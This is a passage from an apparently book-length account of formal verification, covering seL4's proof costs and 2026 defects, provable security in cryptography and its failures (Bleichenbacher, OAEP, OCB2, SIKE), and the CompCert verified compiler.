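Writers quote several different effort figures for seL4, and the figures measure different things.

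| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 2 person-years | Designing and writing the kernel, including the prototype |
| About 20 person-years | All work on the proof |
| 11 person-years | The part of those 20 that was specific to seL4 |
| 9 person-years | The part that went into reusable tools and libraries |
| About 25 person-years | The whole project |
| 6 person-years | The developers' estimate for proving a similar new kernel with the same tools |

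The design and proof work add up to about 22 person-years, so the figure of 25 presumably includes other work or was rounded up. The proof script has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

The figures of 20 and 25 person-years measure the effort it took to show that a kernel could be proved at all. A company planning a similar kernel would start from the estimate of 6 person-years, although that is the developers' forecast and assumes a team as skilled as theirs. Even then, the proof would take about three times as much work as developing the kernel.

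The seL4 team verified 8,700 lines of code in eleven person-years, or between three and four lines per person per working day. A generation earlier, the verifiers of the Encrypted Packet Interface had managed two to six lines a day. Verification had hardly become faster per line, but the seL4 team was proving the full functional correctness of a complicated kernel, with a machine checking every step.

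The proof of seL4's design took almost 8 person-years, and the proof of its code took fewer than 3. Once the verifiers had a detailed, proved design, extending the guarantee to the code took about a third more effort. This weakens the case for stopping at the design, which bears on the dispute between Neumann on one side and Boyer and Moore on the other. The comparison is imperfect, though, because seL4's executable specification was far more detailed than anything an A1 evaluation required.

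### The cost of change and of size

A proof covers one version of the code, so each change needs new proof work. The developers found that the amount of work depended much less on the number of lines changed than on how many existing invariants the change disturbed.

Adding a call that combined a few existing calls took a day of programming and less than a person-week of new proof work. Adding interrupts and full memory management to an early version of the kernel took one and a half to two person-years of proof. The change that needed the most proof work for its size concerned reply capabilities, single-use tokens that let a program answer whoever sent it a message. The kernel creates these tokens during message passing and destroys them after use, but the existing proof relied on capabilities appearing and disappearing only under carefully controlled conditions. The change touched less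 than 5 percent of the code and took about one person-year to verify again.

Invariants also help explain why large systems are so hard to verify, because every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 50 operations and 80 invariants needs 4,000 checks, and doubling both numbers raises that to 16,000. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. He adds that splitting a specification of size n into k equal, independent modules could in theory reduce the effort from n² to k × (n/k)², or n²/k.

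Suppose, for illustration, that verifying a 1,000-line specification takes one person-year and that effort grows with the square of the specification's length. A single module with a 10,000-line specification then takes 10², or 100, person-years, while ten independent modules with 1,000-line specifications take 10 person-years in total. If describing the connections between the modules makes each specification 30 percent longer, the total rises to 10 × 1.3², or about 17 person-years, which is still about a sixth of the effort for the single module.

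The same rule turns 11 person-years into 11 million for a mainstream kernel about a thousand times the size of seL4. If engineers could divide that kernel into a thousand independent parts, each as large as seL4, the total would be 11,000 person-years. Neither number is a reliable forecast, since the rule comes from much smaller systems, but the gap between them explains why the developers care so much about isolation. A kernel that keeps programs apart lets people verify each one separately, or leave most of them unverified.

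seL4 itself doesn't divide well. Its designers had already removed everything that could run elsewhere, and what was left is so interdependent that Heiser sees little internal modularity to exploit. Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, describes the pressure this creates as more people adopt the kernel and it has to support more processors, configurations and features. Each addition makes seL4 more useful but gives the verifiers more to do. The proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million, while the kernel is still only 10,000 to 12,000 lines long.

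### From a helicopter to electric cars

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best-known trial of seL4. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 and included the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. The engineers first moved the helicopter's existing programs, and the Linux system they ran on, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, much as Digital had done with VMS. Then they took the parts most important for safety out of the virtual machine and ran them separately, with seL4 controlling which parts could communicate. They did this without rewriting all of the helicopter's software.

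Attackers hired for the programme received full control of the virtual machine that handled the camera but could not get from there into the rest of the system. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Project members reported that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. The safety pilot on board didn't touch the controls.

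Most of the helicopter's software had not been proved correct. Its engineers protected the critical programs by placing a small proved component between them and the vulnerable ones, which avoids most of the work of proving a large system. This works only when engineers can say in advance which parts are critical and what each part needs to exchange with the others. seL4 would not have stopped the camera software from sending false pictures to a program with permission to receive them.

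In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security conference to "steal this drone". The drone ran on seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised it. Schell's point about failed tiger teams applies here, but the HACMS test is somewhat more persuasive than the DEF CON challenge because its attackers started from inside the machine.

Commercial use came later. The Chinese carmaker NIO first used seL4 in the ONVO L60 in 2024 and has since added it to updated versions of other models. Heiser also mentions an aircraft-to-ground communication system and unspecified national security systems. NIO's choice shows that seL4 is good enough for a mass-produced product, but it is weaker evidence that companies will pay for proof, because the kernel and its proofs are free and NIO may have wanted the kernel's speed or separation of programs as much as the proofs.

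Governments have paid for much of the proof work. The Australian Research Council funded the confidentiality proof for RISC-V, according to the seL4 Foundation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the equivalent work on 64-bit Arm processors (Proofcraft, 2026). Proofcraft also has contracts under programmes run by DARPA and Germany's Cyberagentur. Few users have a reason to buy a further proof on their own, like the payments company's customers in the earlier example, so a public body pays for it and everyone can use the result.

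### Why few people can use it

A company that adopts seL4 gets a kernel without a file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Designing a fast and flexible system on top of it requires expertise that takes a long time to acquire. He writes that most successful deployments so far were built either in close collaboration with seL4's creators or by companies that hired several graduates of UNSW, the Sydney university where the group now works. He acknowledges that this has held back adoption.

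His group's answer is LionsOS, a ready-made operating system for devices such as payment terminals. It consists of small modules, most under 500 lines, each running as a separate program under seL4. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, where the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Developers can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine, though this is somewhat slower. The seL4 Foundation's website runs on LionsOS. Other parts are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the group announced a LionsOS firewall in Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) as a proof of concept with very limited functions. It hoped volunteers would improve the firewall enough for the group to use on its own network.

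In 2016 Heiser forecast that the cost gap between verified and ordinary software would close in a few years. His 2026 article claims more narrowly that seL4's original proof took no more effort than conventional engineering of high-assurance code, the kind written under the strictest industrial procedures. He also says that only a highly reusable component can justify this effort, which suggests that the gap with ordinary software has not closed, because otherwise less reusable components would be worth proving too.

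He is more hopeful about the small modules of LionsOS. Early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify them, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between modules, so each can be checked in isolation. Researchers have also begun to test language models on seL4's theorems. Either development could lower the cost per component, but the 2016 forecast has not come true for hand-written proofs like the original one.

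### Proofs and defects in 2026

Proofcraft completed two long-awaited seL4 proofs in 2026. In June, it finished proving functional correctness on RISC-V for the mixed-criticality version, which limits how much processor time each program can take. A car needs these limits to let a brake controller share a processor with less important programs. Proofcraft calls mixed-criticality support the largest new feature in the kernel and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. In August, it finished the confidentiality proof for the standard version on 64-bit Arm, where it had already proved correctness and integrity.

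NIO's first seL4 car went on sale about two years before anyone had proved the mixed-criticality version of the kernel correct on any processor. If the car uses that version, its kernel had no complete correctness proof at launch. Products that run one seL4 kernel across several processor cores also lack a complete proof, because the proofs still cover only a single core. Proofcraft is working on a proof for systems that run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, so that each copy behaves much like the verified single-core kernel.

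The information-flow proof used to require a timetable, fixed when developers built the kernel, that gave each group of programs the same slices of time while the machine ran. Since version 15.0.0, a system can switch between timetables, for instance from long slices during start-up to short ones in normal use. Proofcraft verified this change too.

With the release of version 16.0.0 on 22 July 2026, the seL4 Foundation listed three security defects in seL4, two of which affected verified configurations.

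The more serious of these let a program crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. A program could keep a capability for a page of memory after removing the table that gave the page its address. If it then requested an update of the processor's cache for that page, the kernel used the old address without checking that it was still valid, and crashed. This defect was present in every earlier version. Klein and colleagues had written that nothing could crash seL4 if their assumptions held, and one of those assumptions was that the cache was handled correctly.

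The other affected a register, a small storage location inside the processor, on Arm machines set up to run virtual machines. seL4 did not save and restore the register properly when switching between threads, so one thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The verifiers had assumed this switching code was correct. The bug resembles the leak that Anna Lyons found in 2012.

The third defect was worse than the first two, but it affected only an unverified configuration for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. A malicious virtual machine and an accomplice outside it could make the kernel run arbitrary code. Two earlier releases also fixed faults of kinds that the proof rules out wherever it applies. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists a crash caused by a null pointer in an unverified configuration. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0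 Release* lists a case in which the kernel could keep using memory it had already freed, after a program deleted a virtual processor whose floating-point state was still active.

These records allow a rare comparison between proved and unproved code from the same project. The comparison favours the proved code, since the reported defects lie outside it, but it is not controlled. The developers say they had not thoroughly tested the configuration with the null pointer fault, and code for virtual machines is difficult to write. They also decide for themselves whether a defect lies in the proved code. Still, they had little to gain from publishing a critical crash in a verified configuration, and their description is specific enough for others to check.

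Work on new proofs helped to find some of the faults corrected in version 16.0.0. For version 17.0.0, the developers also audited code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, and fixed problems in unverified configurations. In their announcement, they thank Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting a number of the issues, but don't explain how Anthropic found them. They mention no defect in proved code and leave the individual faults to the release notes. They describe the audit as strengthening the parts of seL4 for which the proofs provide no guarantees, so it gives little evidence of whether the proved code would survive the same scrutiny.

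## Security proofs in cryptography

Kernels with proofs are still rare, but new cryptographic designs now normally come with a security proof. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, date this change to the late 1990s. The two mathematicians, who are the best-known critics of the practice, write that anyone who proposes a protocol without a proof should expect sharp criticism and rejection. Shostack + Friends' *On Provable Security* (2006) quotes a post in which Eric Rescorla, who later edited the main standard for encrypting web traffic, describes such proofs as obligatory for new cryptosystems.

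Cryptographic security proofs are much smaller than seL4's. They usually cover a design that fits on a few pages and leave out the code, which researchers began to verify later. People write and check most of these proofs by hand, so most are not formal verification.

Before the 1980s, cryptographers used a version of penetrate and patch. They trusted a scheme because skilled attackers had failed to break it for years, which is the kind of evidence Schell distrusted when it came from tiger teams.

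### Security as a game

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's published key, but only the receiver has the private key that decrypts it. The argument for the security of RSA, the best-known scheme, was that nobody knew how to reverse it without factoring a very large number into its two primes.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out in *Probabilistic Encryption* that a function that is hard to reverse for a random number might be easy to reverse for an English sentence, or might leak part of the message. One of their examples was playing cards over the telephone, where learning even the colour of a hidden card spoils the game. RSA on its own also encrypts the same message the same way every time, so an eavesdropper who expects "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and see which one matches.

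They required instead that whatever an attacker can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form (the ciphertext), the attacker could have worked out without it. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time, using random choices. The public key includes a number n, the product of two secret primes. If n is 21, which is far too small for real use, arithmetic wraps around at 21, so 5² = 25 counts as 4. Leaving aside numbers that share a factor with 21, the squares are 1, 4 and 16. Three other numbers, 5, 17 and 20, are not squares but pass the usual quick test for one. The sender picks a random square to send a 1 and one of these lookalikes to send a 0. The receiver, who knows that 21 = 3 × 7, tells them apart by dividing by 3, since squares leave a remainder of 1 and lookalikes leave 2.

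When n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell squares from lookalikes without knowing n's prime factors. Goldwasser and Micali could not prove that none exists, so they assumed it. They then proved that anyone who could learn anything about an encrypted message could also tell squares from lookalikes.

Their scheme was robust but hardly practical, because with a 2,048-bit n, every bit of the message becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext. Blum and Goldwasser's *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information* soon described a scheme that had a security proof and compared favourably with RSA in both computing time and message size.

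The guarantee covered only attackers who listen. The public key also contains one lookalike, say 5, which senders use to make others. Multiply a square by 5 and the result is a lookalike: 4 × 5 = 20. So an attacker can flip an encrypted bit in transit without knowing what it was. Cryptographers therefore moved to a stronger definition, indistinguishability under chosen ciphertext attack, or IND-CCA. It describes a game between an attacker and a referee:

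1. The referee generates a public and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker sends the referee any ciphertexts they like, and the referee decrypts them.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it, and returns the ciphertext c.
4. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, of anything except c itself.
5. The attacker guesses which message c contains.

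Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between their chance of winning and ½. A scheme is secure for given values of t, q and ε if no attacker who runs for time t and asks for q decryptions has an advantage greater than ε. The definition limits attackers' requests and computing time but not their methods, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of.

An attacker can always win this game against Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. Suppose the attacker offers the messages 0 and 1 and receives the ciphertext c = 4. They multiply it by 5, which flips the encrypted bit, and ask for the decryption of 20. The rules permit this because 20 is not c. The referee answers 0, so c must encrypt 1.

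Agreement on definitions helped the field a great deal. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) compared three early definitions of security against eavesdroppers, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao. The definitions looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, so nobody had to choose between them. However, in 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found several discrepancies in how cryptographers had been stating IND-CCA, one of the settled definitions.

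### A reduction, step by step

The proofs themselves are reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Goldwasser and Micali retell an early one by Michael Rabin, about a variant of RSA that encrypts a message m as m², again starting over at n. Suppose somebody has a box that takes any square and returns one of its square roots. Here is how to factor 21 with it:

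1. Pick a number at random, say 2, and square it to get 4.
2. Give 4 to the box. It has four square roots: 2, 5, 16 and 19.
3. If the box returns 2 or 19 (which counts as −2), start again with another number.
4. If it returns 5, subtract 2 to get 3, which is a factor of 21. If it returns 16, subtract 2 to get 14, which shares the factor 7 with 21.

The box receives only the 4, which doesn't reveal which root was squared, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The same steps work when n has hundreds of digits. So if factoring is hard, no such box exists.

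Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that this guarantee is narrow. Rabin's proof doesn't rule out a box that works only when the root is an English sentence. Such a box could still decrypt everyone's mail, but it would be useless for factoring, because a number picked at random almost never encodes a sentence.

Rabin's encryption scheme has a security proof against eavesdroppers, which shows how to factor the modulus n using any device that decrypts ciphertexts. A receiver who decrypts ciphertexts for strangers is such a device, so an attacker who gets a few answers can use the method in the proof to factor n and read every message. The scheme therefore fails completely in the IND-CCA game, where the attacker can request decryptions.

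### What a loose reduction is worth

Some reductions have to run the attacker's program many times, which weakens their guarantee. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who did most to make such proofs useful to engineers, analysed a simple signature scheme. The signer has a function f that anyone can compute but only she can reverse. To sign a message m, she condenses it into a number h(m) with a public hash function, then reverses f on that number to get the signature s = f⁻¹(h(m)). Anyone can verify the signature by checking that f(s) = h(m).

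Suppose someone wants to reverse f on a number y and has a program that forges these signatures. They run the program and answer its hash queries themselves. For every message but one, they pick a random s and answer f(s), so they can also supply the signature s if the program requests it. For the remaining message, chosen at random, they answer y. If the program forges a signature on that message, the forgery is f⁻¹(y). If the program queries q messages, the guess is right about once in q attempts. So if forging takes time t, reversing f takes about q × t.

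The argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised table that returns a fresh random value for each new query. Jean-Sébastien Coron later improved the bound for RSA, replacing the number of hash queries with the number of signatures the attacker obtains from the signer. The second number is usually far smaller, because attackers can compute hashes on their own machines.

Suppose a signature scheme uses a 2,048-bit RSA key, which by the usual estimate takes 2^112 steps to reverse, and an attacker can compute 2^60 hashes and see 2^30 signatures.

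| Reduction | Steps a forger needs, at least | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly tight | 2^112 | about 10^17 years |
| Coron's | 2^82 | about 150 million years |
| Bellare and Rogaway's original | 2^52 | about 52 days |

The key and the scheme are the same in each row. To guarantee 2^112 steps with the original reduction, the signer would need a key that takes 2^172 steps to reverse. Such a key would be roughly 6,000 bits long, and signing would take about 25 times as long.

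Hardly anyone uses larger keys to make up for this loss. Koblitz and Menezes find that standards bodies generally ignore it when they recommend key sizes. That is reasonable if the loss reflects only a clumsy proof, and nobody has found a way to forge these signatures faster than by reversing RSA. But ignoring the loss can leave a scheme less secure than intended. MQDSS, a signature scheme entered in a US government competition, had a proof that gave no figures for specific key sizes. Its designers chose a size meant to withstand 2^128 operations. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2^95 operations, without contradicting the proof.

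### Two ways to encrypt with RSA

RSA alone is too predictable, so software first packs the message into a longer block with some random data. The older format, PKCS 1 v1.5, had no security proof. It puts the bytes 0 and 2 at the front, then random non-zero bytes, then a zero byte and the message.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke it with the multiplication trick described above. An attacker records a ciphertext, multiplies it by the encryption of a number s, and sends it to the server. The server decrypts this and gets the original block times s, which usually looks like nonsense, so it reports an error. Once in many thousands of attempts, the result begins with 0 and 2, and the server accepts the format. The attacker then knows that the block times s lies in a narrow range. After about a million such messages, only one block fits all the ranges, so the attacker can recover it even though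 the server revealed only whether each message had the right format.

Engineers patched the servers but kept the format. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a server that received a bad block was supposed to continue with a random key so that outsiders couldn't tell the block was bad. But servers continued to reveal bad blocks through timing or unusual error messages. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young showed that variants of the attack still worked against major sites, including Facebook and PayPal.

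An alternative had existed since 1994, when Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP. The sender adds a row of zeros to the message, masks the padded message with a hash of a random number, masks the random number with a hash of the masked message, and encrypts both parts with RSA. If an attacker changes the ciphertext, unmasking produces garbage that almost certainly lacks the zeros, so the receiver rejects it. The paper included a proof that most cryptographers thought covered chosen ciphertext attacks.

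The original proof of OAEP's security was meant to cover every trapdoor permutation, the class of functions that includes RSA. Shoup (2000), in *OAEP Reconsidered*, found a gap in the proof that had gone unnoticed for years and showed that no standard reduction could fill it. Other cryptographers soon proved OAEP secure under the stronger assumption that attackers can't recover even part of the function's input. For RSA this assumption is no stronger than the original one, because anyone who could recover that part could recover the rest. The repaired proof therefore covered RSA, though with a looser bound.

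OAEP's proof failed, but this did not harm its users. Users of the older format, which had no proof, were exposed to attacks for two decades. In 2001, James Manger found that an attacker could decrypt OAEP messages if the receiver revealed, through timing or error messages, why it had rejected a ciphertext. OAEP's structure still made this mistake easier to avoid than the older format did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because far more systems used the older format and attackers had more reason to study it.

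OAEP needed only two extra hash computations per message, which took almost no time compared with RSA itself. TLS did not adopt it. The 2008 version of the standard described OAEP as more secure but kept the old format for compatibility with earlier versions.

### How proofs entered the standards

The Digital Signature Algorithm had no security proof when the US National Security Agency proposed it in the early 1990s. A version with a proof would have needed much longer signatures, and Koblitz and Menezes observe that a scheme at the time could be rejected for inefficiency but not for lacking a proof. Bellare and Rogaway's programme, which they called practice-oriented provable security, removed much of this conflict between efficiency and provability. They worked with components engineers already used, such as hash functions, accepted idealisations like the random oracle, and stated security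 bounds in actual numbers of steps and queries.

Early security proofs for TLS did not rule out practical attacks because they omitted or simplified details of the protocol. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the protocol's way of combining encryption with a check against tampering was secure, and wrote that current implementations were safe. His proof left out the padding that TLS adds to messages. Two years later other researchers used the padding and a timing difference to recover plaintext. TLS 1.1, in 2006, removed most of the timing difference, and its designers thought the remainder was too small to exploit. In 2011 a new proof covered padding but assumed that an outsider could not tell different errors apart. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining timing difference.

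With TLS 1.3, security analysis came before deployment instead of after it. Rescorla's *TLS 1.3* lists the use of modern security analysis among the new version's objectives, alongside speed and privacy. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi's *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate* reports that after 18 drafts the working group asked researchers to analyse the protocol before publication. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, call the three-year collaboration with academics unprecedented. They had earlier built a machine-readable model of draft 10, and when they added a proposed feature that let clients prove their identity late in a connection, they found an attack on it. Changing a draft took the working group some discussion, whereas changing a protocol already running on millions of servers had taken twenty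 years in Bleichenbacher's case, until TLS 1.3 dropped RSA encryption altogether.

The TLS 1.3 standard was published in August 2018. The following March, Drucker and Gueron described an attack on connections in which two devices already share a key. An intruder sends a device's own messages back to it, and the device accepts them as its partner's. The existing proofs did not cover this attack because they assumed that each shared key belonged to one client and one server, while real devices may play both roles. Researchers have continued to analyze the published version. For example, Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2021) proved that its method for deriving keys is secure under concrete assumptions, against an attacker who controls how both sides are configured.

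The next big test was replacing RSA and similar schemes, which a large quantum computer could break. The US standards agency NIST opened a competition for replacements in 2016. It adopted IND-CCA as the target for general-purpose encryption and said it would consider proofs but not require them. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

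Supporters of lattice schemes, the family that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, point to theorems that turn a method for solving average instances of one lattice problem into a method for solving the hardest instances of another. Koblitz, Menezes and their co-authors calculated that, under the best-known of these theorems, a method that solves the average problem in time T gives one that solves the hard problem in time 2^504 × T. That is far longer than a brute-force search of 256-bit keys would take, so the theorem gives no security guarantee at realistic sizes. Designers set key sizes by estimating the best known attacks, much as they would have without a theorem.

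SLH-DSA is based on SPHINCS+, whose security proof contained a flaw carried over from an earlier scheme. Chris Peikert noticed that the proof relied on a property that a random function almost certainly lacks, and that the obvious fix loosened the security bound by a factor of about 2^60. The designers have since dealt with the problem.

### How proved schemes failed

Anna Lyons's leak and Rowhammer, described earlier, concerned the gap between a sound proof and a machine. A simpler failure is a proof that is wrong, as happened in cryptography with OCB2, a method of encrypting data so that the receiver can also detect tampering. OCB2 was published in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge messages after seeing a single encryption of almost entirely known text. They did not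 think their attack threatened secrecy, but within weeks Iwata (2018) built on their result and one by Bertram Poettering to show how to recover messages as well, in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*.

In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) traced the fault to a component that is secure only under certain restrictions on its use, which OCB2 sometimes breaks. Each part of the argument looked right, and for 14 years nobody who checked the proof noticed that the parts did not fit together. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted on the day he heard of the attack that the successor, OCB3, seemed safe.

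Koblitz and Menezes list ten important schemes whose proofs turned out to contain errors. Seven of those proofs appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. The two blame deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. Many of the errors were repairable, as with OAEP, but users can't know that in advance.

SIKE failed for a different reason, which was that the mathematical problem its security rested on proved easier to solve than expected. The problem concerns isogenies, which are maps between certain curves. The underlying protocol, SIDH, dated from 2011. Castryck and Decru (2023) recall in their conference slides that NIST moved SIKE forward to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. They had broken it by the end of that month. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that their program solved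 Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in under five minutes on one processor core. It broke the smallest proposed version in under an hour and the largest, meant for the highest security level, in about 20 hours.

The reduction in SIKE's proof was still correct, but its assumption was false. During the protocol, the two sides publish where their secret maps send certain points, and the attack depends on this information. Hiroshi Onuki explained days later in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* (2022) that the attack did not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny without that information. SIKE needed a more specialised assumption, which fewer people had tried to break. David Jao, who co-invented SIDH, accepted the result at once. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), he mentioned a modification that might stop the attack, but warned that attacks only get better.

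In March 2025, NIST hedged against a similar failure in lattices by selecting HQC, another candidate from SIKE's round, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, so a breakthrough in attacking lattices should not affect its security.

Yehuda Lindell's 2009 security proof for Bluetooth pairing described a slightly different protocol from the real one. In Bluetooth pairing, two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, and then display a six-digit number for their owner to compare. In Lindell's version, the digits depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol they depended only on x. Biham and Neumann showed in 2018 that an intruder could therefore replace both points' y coordinates with zero without changing the digits. A quarter of the time, both devices then ended up with the key 0.

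Side channels are harder to address by correcting a security model. An attacker may measure a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, or deliberately cause it to miscalculate, and the usual security games don't include these attacks. Some cryptographers have proposed definitions that allow a limited amount of leakage, such as half the bits of a key, but Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could know that a real device stays within the limit. A defence against one attack can also enable another. If a chip performs an extra step only when a secret bit is 1, adding a dummy step when the bit is 0 hides the difference. But an attacker who disturbs the chip during the dummy step sees no change in the output, and so learns that the bit is 0.

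### The argument over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes began their campaign with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they posted in 2004 and published in a journal in 2007. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. They don't oppose proofs as such, and they accept that proofs impose discipline and show testers which attacks they can stop looking for. They would prefer the word "argument" because it invites people to ask questions.

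They criticized, among other things, Shoup's 1998 claim that a proof left attackers only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period." OCB2 and Bluetooth are fairly clear evidence against his claim.

Oded Goldreich, a founder of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the critique rested on philosophical flaws and misunderstood the previous 25 years of research. He and others credit rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science. Jonathan Katz called it snobbery to reject proofs in cryptography for falling short of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on this point.

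HMAC is a widely used method of authenticating messages. In 2006 Bellare proved a theorem about a close relative of HMAC and concluded that, with the hash function MD5, it would remain secure for up to 2^44 queries. Koblitz and Menezes found that his reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. If reductions may use such information, attackers must be allowed to use it too, and the guarantee drops to at most 2^22 queries, about four million. Bellare answered that his framework had always worked this way and that he had assumed readers would know this. Theorists may accept this answer, but an engineer who had relied on the 2^44 figure would still have been misled.

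The critics list many failures, but they don't say how many proofs there are in total, so their list doesn't show how often proofs fail. By their own count, researchers posted 1,251 papers to the field's main archive in 2018 alone. Protocols without proofs fail too, and Lindell gave their poor record as a reason for analysing Bluetooth. The strongest evidence against proofs would be cases where a proof made a design worse, and Koblitz and Menezes give a few. In one, Krawczyk redesigned a key-agreement protocol called MQV so that he could prove it secure, and dropped a check on incoming keys that his proof seemed not to need. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof had flaws, and some versions of his protocol were open to that attack again.

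The two critics trust random oracles more than many theorists do. They wrote in 2019 that the only known failures were contrived schemes that nobody would use. That is no longer quite true. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. Whichever real hash function replaces the random oracle, an attacker who can choose the program can get a false result accepted. The attack doesn't break OAEP or ordinary signatures, but it weakens the case for treating random oracles as a harmless idealisation.

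### Why proof was affordable here

OAEP takes a few lines to describe, while seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code. A cryptographic proof often fits in the appendix of a conference paper, and universities pay for most of these proofs because researchers need publications. A company that adopts the scheme pays nothing for the proof, so the cost C in the earlier rule is close to zero for the company, and even a small reduction in risk is worth having. The same algorithm may then run in billions of devices, which spreads the cost of the proof more widely than any kernel could.

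A designer also doesn't have to ask each customer what secure encryption means, because IND-CCA suits banks as well as messaging apps. The Orange Book's secrecy rules, by contrast, suited almost nobody outside government. NIST could write the IND-CCA definition into a competition and receive dozens of entries designed to meet it.

When provable security made a scheme less efficient to run, people mostly went without it. They rejected longer signatures for the Digital Signature Algorithm, and they don't enlarge their keys to make up for loose reductions. TLS did not adopt OAEP, even though it added almost no overhead, because old software would have stopped working.

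The guarantee also takes less work to obtain because it is conditional. Goldwasser and Micali noted in 1984 that no one had proved even modest lower bounds on the difficulty of the problems complexity theorists consider hardest. Anyone who proved a public-key scheme secure without assumptions would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Cryptographers instead base many schemes on a few problems they assume are hard, and invite everyone to attack those problems. Such a guarantee deserves more confidence the harder people have tried to solve the underlying problem. Mathematicians have worked on factoring for centuries, but SIKE's problem was 11 years old when it was broken, and relatively few specialists had studied it.

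## Verified compilers and cryptographic code in commercial use

Most cryptographic proofs cover only the design, but researchers have also proved that much of the code in a compiler and in several cryptographic libraries is correct. Nuclear power stations now rely on the compiler, and web browsers contain some of the cryptographic code.

### What CompCert's theorem promises

Compiler bugs are hard to spot because the source code looks right. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe how the GCC compiler in one release of Ubuntu Linux translated a short function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255. Because of such bugs, a program can misbehave even if its source code has been proved correct.

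CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it doesn't make such mistakes. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at INRIA, the French computer science institute, first released it in 2008. The theorem, as Leroy explains it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, concerns a source program S and the compiled code C that the compiler produces from it:

if S is safe, then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.

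A program's behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it stops. A program is safe if it never does anything the C language leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. CompCert's theorem is another refinement result, but it covers every program compiled with CompCert, whereas seL4's theorems are about a single program.

CompCert's correctness theorem holds even if the compiler refuses a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover unsafe programs. For example, if a program writes to element 2 of an array that has only elements 0 and 1, the compiled code may overwrite the address the program will return to, as in a buffer overflow, or CompCert may remove the write because nothing reads the value. Careful customers therefore also run an analyser such as Astrée, which can prove that a program contains no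 such errors.

The 2009 version of CompCert translated C in 14 steps, through eight intermediate languages. Leroy proved separately that each step preserves the program's behaviour. Together these proofs show that the whole translation does too, and the proof of one step doesn't depend on how the others work. Compilers divide naturally into such steps, whereas seL4's developers found little in their kernel that they could separate.

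For the hardest algorithms, Leroy used a method that required less proof work. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler must decide which of a program's variables can share one. Suppose a program adds a and b to get c, and afterwards needs b and c but not a. Then a and c can share a register, but a and b can't. Finding a good arrangement for a large function takes a complicated algorithm that would be difficult to prove correct. Leroy left the algorithm unproved and instead wrote a small checker, which he proved correct, to look for variables that share a register when they shouldn't. If it finds any, compilation stops. A bug in the algorithm can slow the compiled program down or prevent compilation, but it can't produce wrong code.

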